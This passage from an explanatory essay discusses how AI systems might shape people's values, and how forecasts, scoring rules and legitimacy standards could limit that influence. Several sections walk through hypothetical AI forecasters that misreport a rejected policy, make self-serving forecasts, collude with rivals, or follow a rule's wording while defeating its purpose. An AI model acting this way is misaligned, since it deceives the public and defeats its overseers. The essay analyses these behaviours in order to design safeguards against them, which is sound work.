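The commenter accepted that the baseline might also prevent good changes that only the AI would have caused. Suppose the AI discovers strong evidence that the practice is harmless, publishes it, and 70% of people come to approve. Undisturbed approval is still 40%, so the AI keeps enforcing the ban against most people's wishes. The AI has no reason to hide the evidence, but it can't respond to what people learn from it. A stricter rule that forbade the AI to change anyone's values would have kept it from publishing the evidence.

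How much benefit this approach loses depends on what the AI is for. The loss is small for a video site, since few people rely on one to improve their values, but it could be most of the benefit for a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

### Why no survey can check the forecast

Ghenis's tests worked because nobody had acted on the forecasts. Once an AI has wide influence, every new survey will reflect that influence, so researchers will have no new data on undisturbed opinion to test their forecasts against. They will have to rely on methods tested on an earlier period and hope that the methods still work.

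Experiments can help over short periods. A company can give some users random recommendations and compare them with everyone else. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects their method needs. Researchers would have to see how the AI's actions turned out for people whose values had developed as if it had never acted, and nobody can be in both situations. Researchers can fill the gap with assumptions, or with a simulation whose rules they wrote.

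It therefore matters who makes the forecast. The formal result assumes that the AI can't choose the rule linking facts about the world to its goal. If the AI makes its own forecast of undisturbed values, it could score better by forecasting values that are easy to satisfy. Suppose it claims that only 5% of people would have approved of the practice, and bans it for a score of 95%. If a later survey finds 40% approval, the AI can attribute the 35-point difference to its own influence, and no one could disprove this from the survey. Developers would need a separate forecaster with nothing to gain from the answer.

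## Forecasting values under each course of action and letting people choose

Developers could ask the AI to forecast what people would come to value under each available policy, and let people choose the policy. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) introduces this kind of forecast with an example from climate science, in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports future temperatures for several scenarios of air pollution. Once the AI has wide influence, nobody can check a forecast of the values people would have held without that influence, but people could at least compare the forecast for the policy they chose with what happened.

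### Why conditioning on the policy helps

Suppose that parliament will legalise a practice if forecasters expect most people to approve of it. Legalisation would provoke a backlash and leave approval at 40%, while approval would reach 60% if the practice stayed illegal. A forecast above 50% leads to 40% approval, and any other forecast leads to 60%, so no single forecast can come true. But the conditional forecast "40% if parliament legalises it and 60% if it doesn't" is correct whatever parliament does, because it takes the law as given and the forecast affects opinion only through the law.

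Boeken and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let A be the action people take, Y the outcome, and do(F) the act of issuing forecast F. Conditioning removes the feedback if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

which means that once we know the action, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. They prove that if we know only which things can affect which, we can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if every route from the forecast to the outcome passes through A.

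A forecast of values can change those values directly, whichever policy is chosen. People who hear that 90% will approve under some policy may start to approve just because they heard the forecast, and conditioning on the policy doesn't remove that effect. Showing the forecasts only to a citizens' jury of a few hundred would limit it, but then most people would have no say in the choice. Forecasters could instead try to measure the effect and allow for it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) does this by treating each past prediction as another input to a model of outcomes. The method can work if, for example, the past predictions varied at random or took only a few distinct values, but it assumes that a prediction affects only the person it is about, while a national forecast of values affects everyone at once.

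The policy also has to be described in detail. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a professor asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without specifying the meal, so the forecaster can still influence what the professor orders. "Let AI advisers discuss moral questions" leaves far more open than the name of a restaurant, because it covers every way the advisers might discuss them over thirty years. Hudson shows that people can search a long list of detailed policies by repeatedly choosing between two halves of it, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million policies, but someone still has to write the list.

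Past data may mislead forecasters too. A country is more likely to legalise a practice if its people are already coming to accept it, so a model trained on history could attribute to the law a change that would have happened anyway. For their main results, Boeken and colleagues assume that no such factor affects both the action and the outcome.

### Scoring a forecaster who has influence

Even if correct conditional forecasts exist, the forecaster needs a reason to report them. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. The rule is proper if reporting its true beliefs maximizes the forecaster's expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The quadratic score, which is the negative of the squared error from the earlier examples, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability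 the forecaster gave to what happened. Developers train language models on a version of the logarithmic score.

Both rules reward honesty only if the forecast can't change the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when it can. Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is out, which makes it a fixed point. But a forecaster with influence can also improve its score by reducing disagreement, as in the earlier examples. They prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are populations in which exactly one forecast would come true but a different forecast scores better. If we drew a smooth response function at random, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast would almost never be one that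 comes true, leaving aside forecasts at the extremes.

They also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. With the quadratic score and a yes-or-no question, the forecast's error is at most the population's sensitivity times the forecast's distance from 50%. The earlier population with v = 0.2 + 0.4f reaches this limit. Its best-scoring forecast is 0%, but 20% of people then approve, so the error is 20 points, or 0.4 times 50 points.

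For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct other proper rules that make this error as small as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. The rules are hardly practical, because they must penalize a small mistake exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructs rules for yes-or-no predictions that discourage manipulation, in a model where the user can audit the expert.

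With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every population of a given sensitivity. This limit applies to Ghenis's projection, which divides people among five outlooks. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated five outcomes with randomly generated responses and the quadratic score. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the result was 0.100, about the same as putting 7% of the population in the wrong group.

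### Misreporting a policy to prevent its choice

Conditional forecasts give the forecaster a different way to cheat. Suppose 35% of people approve of a practice today, and the public must choose between two policies for AI advisers. Under a facts-only policy, the advisers may not discuss moral questions, and 40% of people would later approve of the practice. Under an open policy, the advisers may discuss anything, and 90% would later approve. Since most people disapprove today, suppose the public chooses whichever policy has the lower forecast approval.

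An honest forecaster reports 40% for the facts-only policy and 90% for the open one, and the public chooses the facts-only policy. If each person's answer is scored by squared error, the expected error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A dishonest forecaster reports 95% for the facts-only policy and 90% for the open one. The public then chooses the open policy, and the expected error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A later survey matches the reported 90% exactly. No survey can expose the false 95%, because the public never tries the facts-only policy.

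Forecasters may also gain by misreporting their forecast for the policy people do choose, as *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) illustrates. Suppose instead that people like the open policy for other reasons, but would reject it if they expected approval above 80%. Reporting 80% gets the policy through. The expected error is then 0.10, slightly worse than that of an honest forecast of the same policy but much better than 0.24. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this for every way people might choose, as long as some outcomes are easier to predict than others.

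One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well the chosen policy turns out for whoever chose it. This gives them both the same interests, but someone first has to define "well". Hudson warns that the method can fail if outcomes change what the decision maker wants, which is always possible when the forecasts are about values. If people judged the result by the values they ended up with, the forecaster would gain by recommending whichever policy changed their values so that they were most pleased with the result.

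Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the gap between the forecast and the distribution that results. If a survey of n people finds a share p̂ who approve, the penalty for a forecast f is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1),

where the second term corrects for sampling error. An honest forecaster then expects a penalty of zero under either policy, so it has no reason to steer people to the open one. But it would also lose nothing by lying about the policy that people reject.

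The correction assumes that each answer is an independent draw from the distribution being forecast, but people in one society share a history, so their answers are correlated. Suppose approval under the facts-only policy would end up at either 20% or 60%, depending on events nobody can foresee. A forecast of 40% would miss by 20 points either way, for an expected penalty of 0.04 however many people the survey reached. If the open policy would reliably produce 90% approval, its expected penalty would be zero, and the forecaster would again have a reason to steer people towards it.

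### Two forecasters in a zero-sum contest

Hudson's solution is to have several forecasters report on every policy and to score each one relative to the others. With n forecasters, the score of forecaster i after people choose policy a is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢₐ, qₐ) − (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ s(pⱼₐ, qₐ), summing over all the others, j.

Here s is an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule, pᵢₐ is forecaster i's report for policy a, and qₐ is the true distribution under that policy. The forecasters' scores add up to zero. If one forecaster steers people to a policy that is easier to predict, its rivals' accuracy improves too, and the benefit cancels.

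Hudson pairs this score with an "optimistic" way of choosing. For each policy, people look only at the forecast they like best, then choose the policy whose best forecast they like most. In the example, the public prefers lower approval, so only the lower of the two forecasts for each policy counts. The table shows the expected scores when both forecasters honestly report 90% for the open policy.

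| First forecaster on the facts-only policy | Second forecaster on the facts-only policy | Policy chosen | First forecaster's score | Second forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Facts-only | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | Open | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 40% | Facts-only | −0.30 | +0.30 |

If both forecasters lie, either one can gain 0.30 by switching to the truth, so a joint lie won't last unless they collude. Hudson's theorem generalises this to two or more forecasters who all know the true distributions, and a decision maker with definite preferences. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports that no forecaster can improve on alone, the decision maker chooses the policy they would most want if fully informed. All the forecasters report truthfully on that policy, and none gains by lying about the other policies. A further theorem shows that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes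 alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Ordinary training for accuracy is therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts.

The condition that all forecasters know the truth is hard to meet. Suppose the second forecaster knows nothing and says 50% for both policies, and the public averages the two reports. The second forecaster's expected error is 0.25 under either policy. The first forecaster would beat it by only 0.01 under the facts-only policy but by 0.16 under the open one, so it again has a reason to steer the public's choice. It could report 100% for the facts-only policy and 90% for the open one. The averages would then be 75% and 70%, and the public would choose the open policy. Two copies of one model would have the same beliefs, but they would also make the same mistakes, and the theorem only ensures that they report what they believe.

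Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured actions that looked good in the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let training reward forecasts for their effect on the choice. Without the zero-sum score, models became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at the same point. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and results both kept rising. The score also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. One version, in which the competing forecasts differed slightly, reduced it faster and further than removing the reward for steering did.

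The simulation had fixed preferences and outcomes that the researcher could look up, so it supports the mechanism without testing it on anything like human values. The theorem also assumes that forecasters can influence the world only through the choice of policy. A forecaster that also advised the public could beat its rival by moving opinion towards its own forecast.

### Choosing between 40% and 90%

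Suppose all of this works and everyone knows for certain that approval will be 40% under the facts-only policy and 90% under the open one. Suppose also that each person wants the future in which more people share their view of the practice.

| Who judges | Prefer the facts-only policy | Prefer the open policy |
|---|---|---|
| People today | 65% | 35% |
| People who have lived under the facts-only policy | 60% | 40% |
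| People who have lived under the open policy | 10% | 90% |

Each policy would have majority support among the people whose values it had shaped. Both forecasts are correct, but neither is a reason to think one future is better. Someone who considers the practice harmless may welcome the open policy, and someone who considers the practice cruel may dread it, but they would have held those opinions without the forecasts. Forecasts of happiness or social conflict under each policy might help, although people would still have to decide how much weight to give happiness and conflict.

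If people today decide, they choose the facts-only policy by 65% to 35%. Hudson's theorem assumes this kind of decision maker, whose preferences exist before the forecasts. But letting people today decide restores the authority of present values, which the forecast was meant to replace. A vote on the two policies would also reflect the momentary framing and tribal signalling that Ghenis hoped to avoid. Better forecasts could even help people entrench their mistakes. If a slaveholding society learned that general schooling would turn 90% of its descendants against slavery, it might close the schools.

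People who know the likely effects of a policy can still choose better than people who don't. Some might take the forecast as a sign that their own view is mistaken, if they believed that good arguments would change their descendants' minds. But the forecast would still be 90% if the advisers had worn people down instead.

Letting the forecast values decide between the policies is circular. The values people would hold under each policy, open or facts-only, favour that policy, so we would have to know which policy to choose before we could know which forecast should decide. Conditional forecasts therefore leave people with the same kind of choice as when several unconditional forecasts would each come true, except that people can see the alternatives before they choose.

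A rule could break the tie, but we would have to justify the rule. We could choose the policy with the larger majority among the people who lived under it, which would be the open policy, by 90% to 60%. But this rule rewards thorough persuasion, and a third policy that cut approval to 1% would beat both. We could instead choose the policy with more support among people who lived under the other one. The open policy wins again, by 40% to 10%, because the facts-only policy leaves more disagreement and so more people who would have preferred the alternative. An AI that followed this second rule would penalize a policy for preserving diversity of opinion.

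### Favourable circumstances instead of dates

Forecasters could instead ask what people would value in good circumstances, whenever those occurred. Ghenis's projection partly does this, since it describes people who have reflected at length and no longer face scarcity. Others might add open deliberation, reliable information and freedom from manipulation. The forecast would then depend less on accidents, such as an election campaign that turned people against a minority for a few years. We would also have some reason to respect it, because we usually trust judgements more when people make them calmly and know the facts.

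However, nobody can score the forecast unless the circumstances occur. If they never do, the forecast is like the 95% for the rejected policy, and the forecaster isn't penalized for getting it wrong. Competition doesn't help much, because Hudson's score also counts only what happens under the policy people take. Forecasters could test partial versions, for example by predicting how a citizens' assembly will change its members' views after several weekends of discussion. Those conditions are very different from a society without scarcity, but the test would at least identify forecasters who can't predict the effects of deliberation at all.

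Whoever chooses the circumstances also has a lot of control over the result. Even abundance is not a neutral condition, because forecasters have to estimate its effects from people who are already well off. If they assume that money causes the difference between rich and poor Americans' views of same-sex relations, they will predict that under abundance everyone would hold the views of today's rich. A monk might object that comfort dulls moral judgement and that people see most clearly when they live simply. "Freedom from manipulation" is no easier to apply, because people who disagree about a practice often disagree about which of its advocates are manipulative.

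If developers choose the circumstances, their values shape the AI's target. If today's public chooses them by vote, the target depends on present values again. If the people in the forecast choose, someone must first decide which forecast to use. People might still agree to a public vote on circumstances more easily than to a vote on the practice itself, since they often accept a fair procedure before they know whom it will favour. But they would have to vote before seeing the forecasts, because anyone who knew that one set of circumstances led to 80% approval and another to 30% could choose between them to get the result they wanted.

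Forecasters could let rival groups each specify the circumstances they trust, rather than choose one set for everyone. If religious conservatives, socialists and libertarians named very different circumstances and forecast approval of a practice was near 70% under all of them, the choice of circumstances would hardly matter for that practice. If the forecasts ranged from 30% to 80%, people would know that the answer depended largely on that choice. Agreement would be weak evidence that the circumstances didn't matter, though, if every forecast came from the same language model, because the model might have given much the same answer whatever circumstances the groups described.

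## Judging how values change instead of where they end up

A forecast describes where people's values will end up. Developers could instead set a standard for how an AI may affect people's values, without specifying where those values should end up. Suppose approval of a practice would have reached 40% without the AI and reaches 90% with it. By this kind of standard, the AI is at fault if it deceived people, but perhaps not if it published good evidence and let them argue about it, even though approval reaches 90% in both cases.

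In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where legitimacy concerns the procedures by which institutions govern, whatever one thinks of their decisions. Likewise, a value change is legitimate if it came about in a way the person or society can rightly accept as its own, even if it is a change for the worse.

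### Ammann's criterion

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Jazz bores Daniel, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed after a recommender system keeps offering videos about it. All three end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must be in how she acquired it.

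By Ammann's criterion, a value change is illegitimate to the extent that the process behind it impairs the person's ability to determine the change and to correct it, for instance to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult then took away much of her power to choose. Finley's case is mixed. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to like jazz, the recommendations served a company's interests, and compulsive viewing can make it harder to stop. Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point.

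The criterion rules out some good changes. One reader objected that people might welcome a change they couldn't interrupt, much as they might cross a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepts this. Her criterion would forbid pressing a button that instantly turned everyone against war, unless people could somehow back out. It seems reasonable to give up such changes when a powerful AI is involved, because a system that could rewrite everyone's attitude to war could also rewrite their other attitudes, and afterwards there might be nobody who still wanted to object.

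Ammann's worry about preventing legitimate change draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people express what they value as a score, they tend to stop noticing what the score leaves out. Students pursuing grades, for example, may lose their curiosity. A recruiter who reads job applications sometimes discovers a quality the firm hadn't known it wanted. If an AI sorts the applications by the firm's existing criteria, nobody makes that discovery. An AI serving Ghenis's projection could similarly cause a mild form of value lock-in across a whole society, by helping people pursue the five outlooks so efficiently that a sixth never develops.

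### Hard cases

Moral education fails the criterion if the criterion is applied strictly. A four-year-old who learns not to hit other children didn't choose the lesson and can't stop it, yet most people think parents should teach it. Ammann wants to test her account on parenting and education. We could adapt the criterion to allow for moral education by asking what abilities the teaching gives pupils. Pupils who learn tolerance at a school that lets them question it can later revise what they learned, which they might not be able to do if the school punished doubt. This wouldn't entitle an AI to treat adults as pupils, since adults can already decide what they want to learn.

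Suppose an AI shows people strong, accurate evidence that the practice is harmless, and they come to approve of it. They can't return to their old view at will, because they can't choose to forget the evidence. The ability to correct a change must therefore mean being able to check the evidence, hear replies and think again. An AI could undermine this ability using only true statements, by leaving out every fact on the other side or by making claims faster than anyone can check them.

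Gradual influence is harder to judge. Imagine an assistant that plans someone's dinners. At first 10% of its suggestions are vegetarian, and the share rises by two percentage points a month, to just over 80% after three years. By then the user believes that eating meat is wrong. The user chose every meal and could have asked for steak at any time, but didn't notice the change and so had no occasion to resist it.

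People may often fail to notice that a chatbot is influencing their values. In the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements, participants rated the chatbot that was trying to change their views no more convincing than the one that made small talk. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were unaware of the influence. This is weak evidence, because someone can recognise an attempt to persuade and still find it unconvincing. Asking participants directly what the chatbot was trying to do would have been more informative.

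If people can determine a change only when they know about it, the dinner assistant should show its user how its suggestions have shifted and offer to restore the old mix. That would help but might not be enough, because the writing assistant in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment swayed even people who knew about its bias.

The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they can't have. His example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A woman in a society that bars women from most professions may sincerely say she doesn't want a career, though nobody has lied to her or argued with her. Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately learning to want what is available, such as when someone takes up new interests after an injury.

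An AI that simply served the woman's stated preference would help keep her where she is. If it tried to correct her preference, it would be shaping her values itself, and she may really prefer the life she has. The least intrusive course would be to help widen her options, give her accurate information about them and leave the choice to her. An AI can also cause adaptation. If it bans a practice, people may stop wanting it even though the AI never argued against it. A standard for legitimate change therefore has to cover the options an AI removes as well as what it tells people.

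### Telling a change of values from noise

Before judging how a person's values changed, we have to establish that they did change. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues shows how difficult this is. Each of its five planned sessions contained 60 pairs of hypothetical patients, who differed in eight ways, including years of life they would gain, number of dependent children and number of violent crimes committed. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. Over up to two weeks, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. The analysis included only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

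People were less consistent when the choice was close, when they weighed many features, and when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues infer that the changes in their answers weren't just random. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people's moral views changed, because tiredness can also alter an answer most easily when the choice is close.

The researchers then trained models to predict people's choices. They compared 147 people who were steady in both their answers and their apparent reasoning with 153 who were unsteady in both. To estimate a person's reasoning, they fitted a simple statistical model to the choices from each session and looked at the weight on each feature. Models trained on a single person's answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but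 this model did worse for all groups.

For the unsteady group, a model trained on one session also became less accurate as people went on answering, in three of the four sessions tested. Constant noise would make a model wrong more often, but it wouldn't make the error grow. So the way people answered was probably drifting over those two weeks, perhaps because of moral reflection or growing boredom with the task.

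The study's measure of consistency can't distinguish between these. Suppose two people each see the same pair of patients, A and B, twice in each of five sessions.

| Session | First person's choices | Second person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | A, B |
| 2 | A, A | B, A |
| 3 | B, B | B, B |
| 4 | B, B | A, B |
| 5 | B, B | B, A |

Both people chose B six times out of ten, so the measure gives both a consistency of 60%. The order of the answers suggests that the first person changed their mind, while the second never settled on an answer. The first person's record doesn't show why they changed. They may have thought harder about what is fair, read an article about transplants, or started looking at a single feature to finish sooner.

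Keswani and colleagues ran into this problem in their data. Many of the people with steadier answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. An AI should go by their earlier choices, which took more into account, if they were tired, but by their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well. They had asked those who finished all five sessions how they made their decisions, but this didn't establish why anyone's decisions had changed.

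The reasons people give for their new values would help developers judge the change, though people don't always know what changed them. The user of the dinner assistant might give sincere and thoughtful arguments against eating meat without mentioning the assistant's suggestions. Developers would also need a record of what the AI had shown people, and some estimate of its effect.

### What constructive alignment would measure and limit

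Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran's *Constructive Alignment* makes the AI's effect on people's preferences the main thing to govern. They describe preferences in four layers, which are immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Let x be the state of the world, θ a person's preferences, b their beliefs, a the AI's action and m the way the AI presents information and choices. Then

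(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

The next state of the world and the person's next preferences and beliefs all depend on what the AI does now. Carroll and colleagues' model already let an AI change preferences. Kanwal and Tran treat beliefs separately from preferences, and they distinguish the AI's actions from the presentation, which designers choose. For instance, an AI might learn which videos to recommend, while a designer decided that the feed should never end.

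The system then tries to improve its estimate of a person's well-being, but it may use only policies that meet certain conditions, and Kanwal and Tran propose five.

| Condition | What the system would have to estimate | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between layers of preference, such as long hours of work that undermine the family life they are meant to support | Total conflict over time |
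| Reflective endorsement | How much the person would, at the end, prefer that things had gone differently | Regret at the end |
| Bounded influence | The distance between the person's preferences and those they would have had under a baseline policy | The distance at each step, and the total over time |
| Epistemic integrity | Errors in factual beliefs that affect what the person wants | Any expected growth in those errors |
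| Empowerment under uncertainty | How much control the person keeps over their own future | Loss of options, more strictly when the system is unsure what the person wants |

Bounded influence is the most direct limit on value change. If d measures the distance between two sets of preferences and E is the average over possible courses of events, the condition is

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ with the AI], E[θₜ under the baseline]), with Δₜ ≤ δ at every step and Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B.

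Suppose an AI pushes approval of a practice one point further above the baseline every year. Under bounded influence, a limit of δ = 10 points would stop the AI in the eleventh year. Without that limit, the running total would reach 105 in the fourteenth year and exceed a limit of B = 100. So bounded influence can catch the kind of slow change that the dinner assistant's user missed.

However, the ten-point limit restricts how far preferences move regardless of how the AI moves them. An AI that raised approval by 30 points would break the limit whether it used sound evidence or lies. Epistemic integrity separates these cases because the lies would make people's factual beliefs less accurate. Kanwal and Tran apply that condition only to factual errors, so it does not authorize an AI to correct people's moral views.

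Inner coherence and reflective endorsement offer less protection. If the cult were effective enough, Elsa would love jazz at every level of her preferences and regret nothing. Reflective endorsement relies on people's later approval, which a powerful AI could produce. Both conditions would need to be combined with the limits on influence and on false beliefs.

Kanwal and Tran leave much for others to decide, including how to measure the distances, where to set the limits and what baseline to use. For an educational system, they suggest comparing its effects with those of a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. Their paper is a theoretical sketch and reports no test of the method. The system would have to infer preferences and beliefs it can't observe, and judging by the kidney study,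 those inferences would probably be uncertain even over two weeks.

### Who judges the process

Someone has to decide whether a change was legitimate, and the AI can influence the values they judge by. Gerrit Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* uses "performative target shift" for cases where an AI's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. For example, widespread contact with AI may make people more willing to accept AI systems acting on their own. People today might call it manipulation if an assistant secretly steered their politics, but after twenty years with such assistants they might consider it good service and vote to allow it.

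No standard is entirely safe from an AI that can change the values of the people applying it, but a standard for the process can rest partly on facts that don't depend on anyone's values. Auditors can establish whether the AI disclosed that it was trying to change people's minds, whether users could switch it off and whether they could hear opposing views. The AI might lead people to care less about these facts, but the facts would stay the same. Developers could therefore set conditions like these before deployment and allow only a slow public procedure to relax them. The conditions might be mistaken, so it should be possible to revise them, but requiring too much disclosure would do less harm than letting an AI shape the values of the people who judge it.

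Another objection to a procedural standard is that people must still agree on what makes a process fair. Großmann raises this against Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles that a fair process produces, though Großmann thinks the proposal more plausible than assuming one correct set of values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that people with more power, expertise or information will have more influence over any real procedure, so full procedural legitimacy may not be achievable.

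This is right about a complete theory of fairness, but people can rule out clear abuses without one. Suppose they disagree about whether approval of the practice would have been 30% or 55% without the AI. They can still apply a rule that the AI may not move approval by more than 20 points. A campaign that takes approval to 90% breaks the rule on either view, because 90% is at least 35 points above both figures. People who disagree about the practice could also agree that an AI may not lie about it, hide its purpose or stop them from leaving.

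Some evidence suggests that dislike of AI influence crosses political lines. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others were worried about bias. Among those who named a bias, some rejected a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and others a "white male eurocentric" one. But 18% is a minority, and people who dislike bias may still disagree about which systems are biased. They are more likely to agree on banning specific acts, such as giving false figures, than on a general ban on manipulation.

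Ruling out abuses also doesn't fully specify what the AI should aim for. In the permit-or-ban example, a standard for the process would forbid the campaign that raises approval to 90% if it relied on deception. The AI would still have to choose a rule for a practice that 35% of people approve of now and 40% would approve of later. Kanwal and Tran use the person's well-being as the target, but people disagree about what well-being is, and an AI could influence their views on that too.

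Designers with good intentions can still write the standard badly. In bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran mean δ to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula applies it to Δₜ, the whole distance from the baseline at that moment. An AI with a limit of ten points could move approval by all ten at the first step. Limiting the speed would require a separate limit on how much the distance grows between steps. Inner coherence could also have bad effects. Someone who begins to doubt the religion they grew up in may feel torn for years, and an AI required to keep such conflict low might steer them away from the doubt.

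Training may not remove such mistakes. *Who's in Charge?* warns that an AI that substitutes its own value judgements for a user's can disempower the user, even if its intentions are good. The paper also tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. Developers had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but on invented prompts it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that was more likely to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A capable AI might also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, for instance by offering an opt-out that almost nobody finds.

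Mistakes about the process are at least easier to discover than mistakes about what people should value in 2100. Auditors can read records of what a system did, and a trial could show within weeks whether users notice that its suggestions are changing. Some users in *Who's in Charge?* regretted sending messages the chatbot had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Developers can learn from such complaints while a system still has few users, and Kanwal and Tran would make the requirements stricter as its influence grows. The hardest mistake to correct would be one that left people less able to notice the AI's influence or object to it, because the complaints would then stop.
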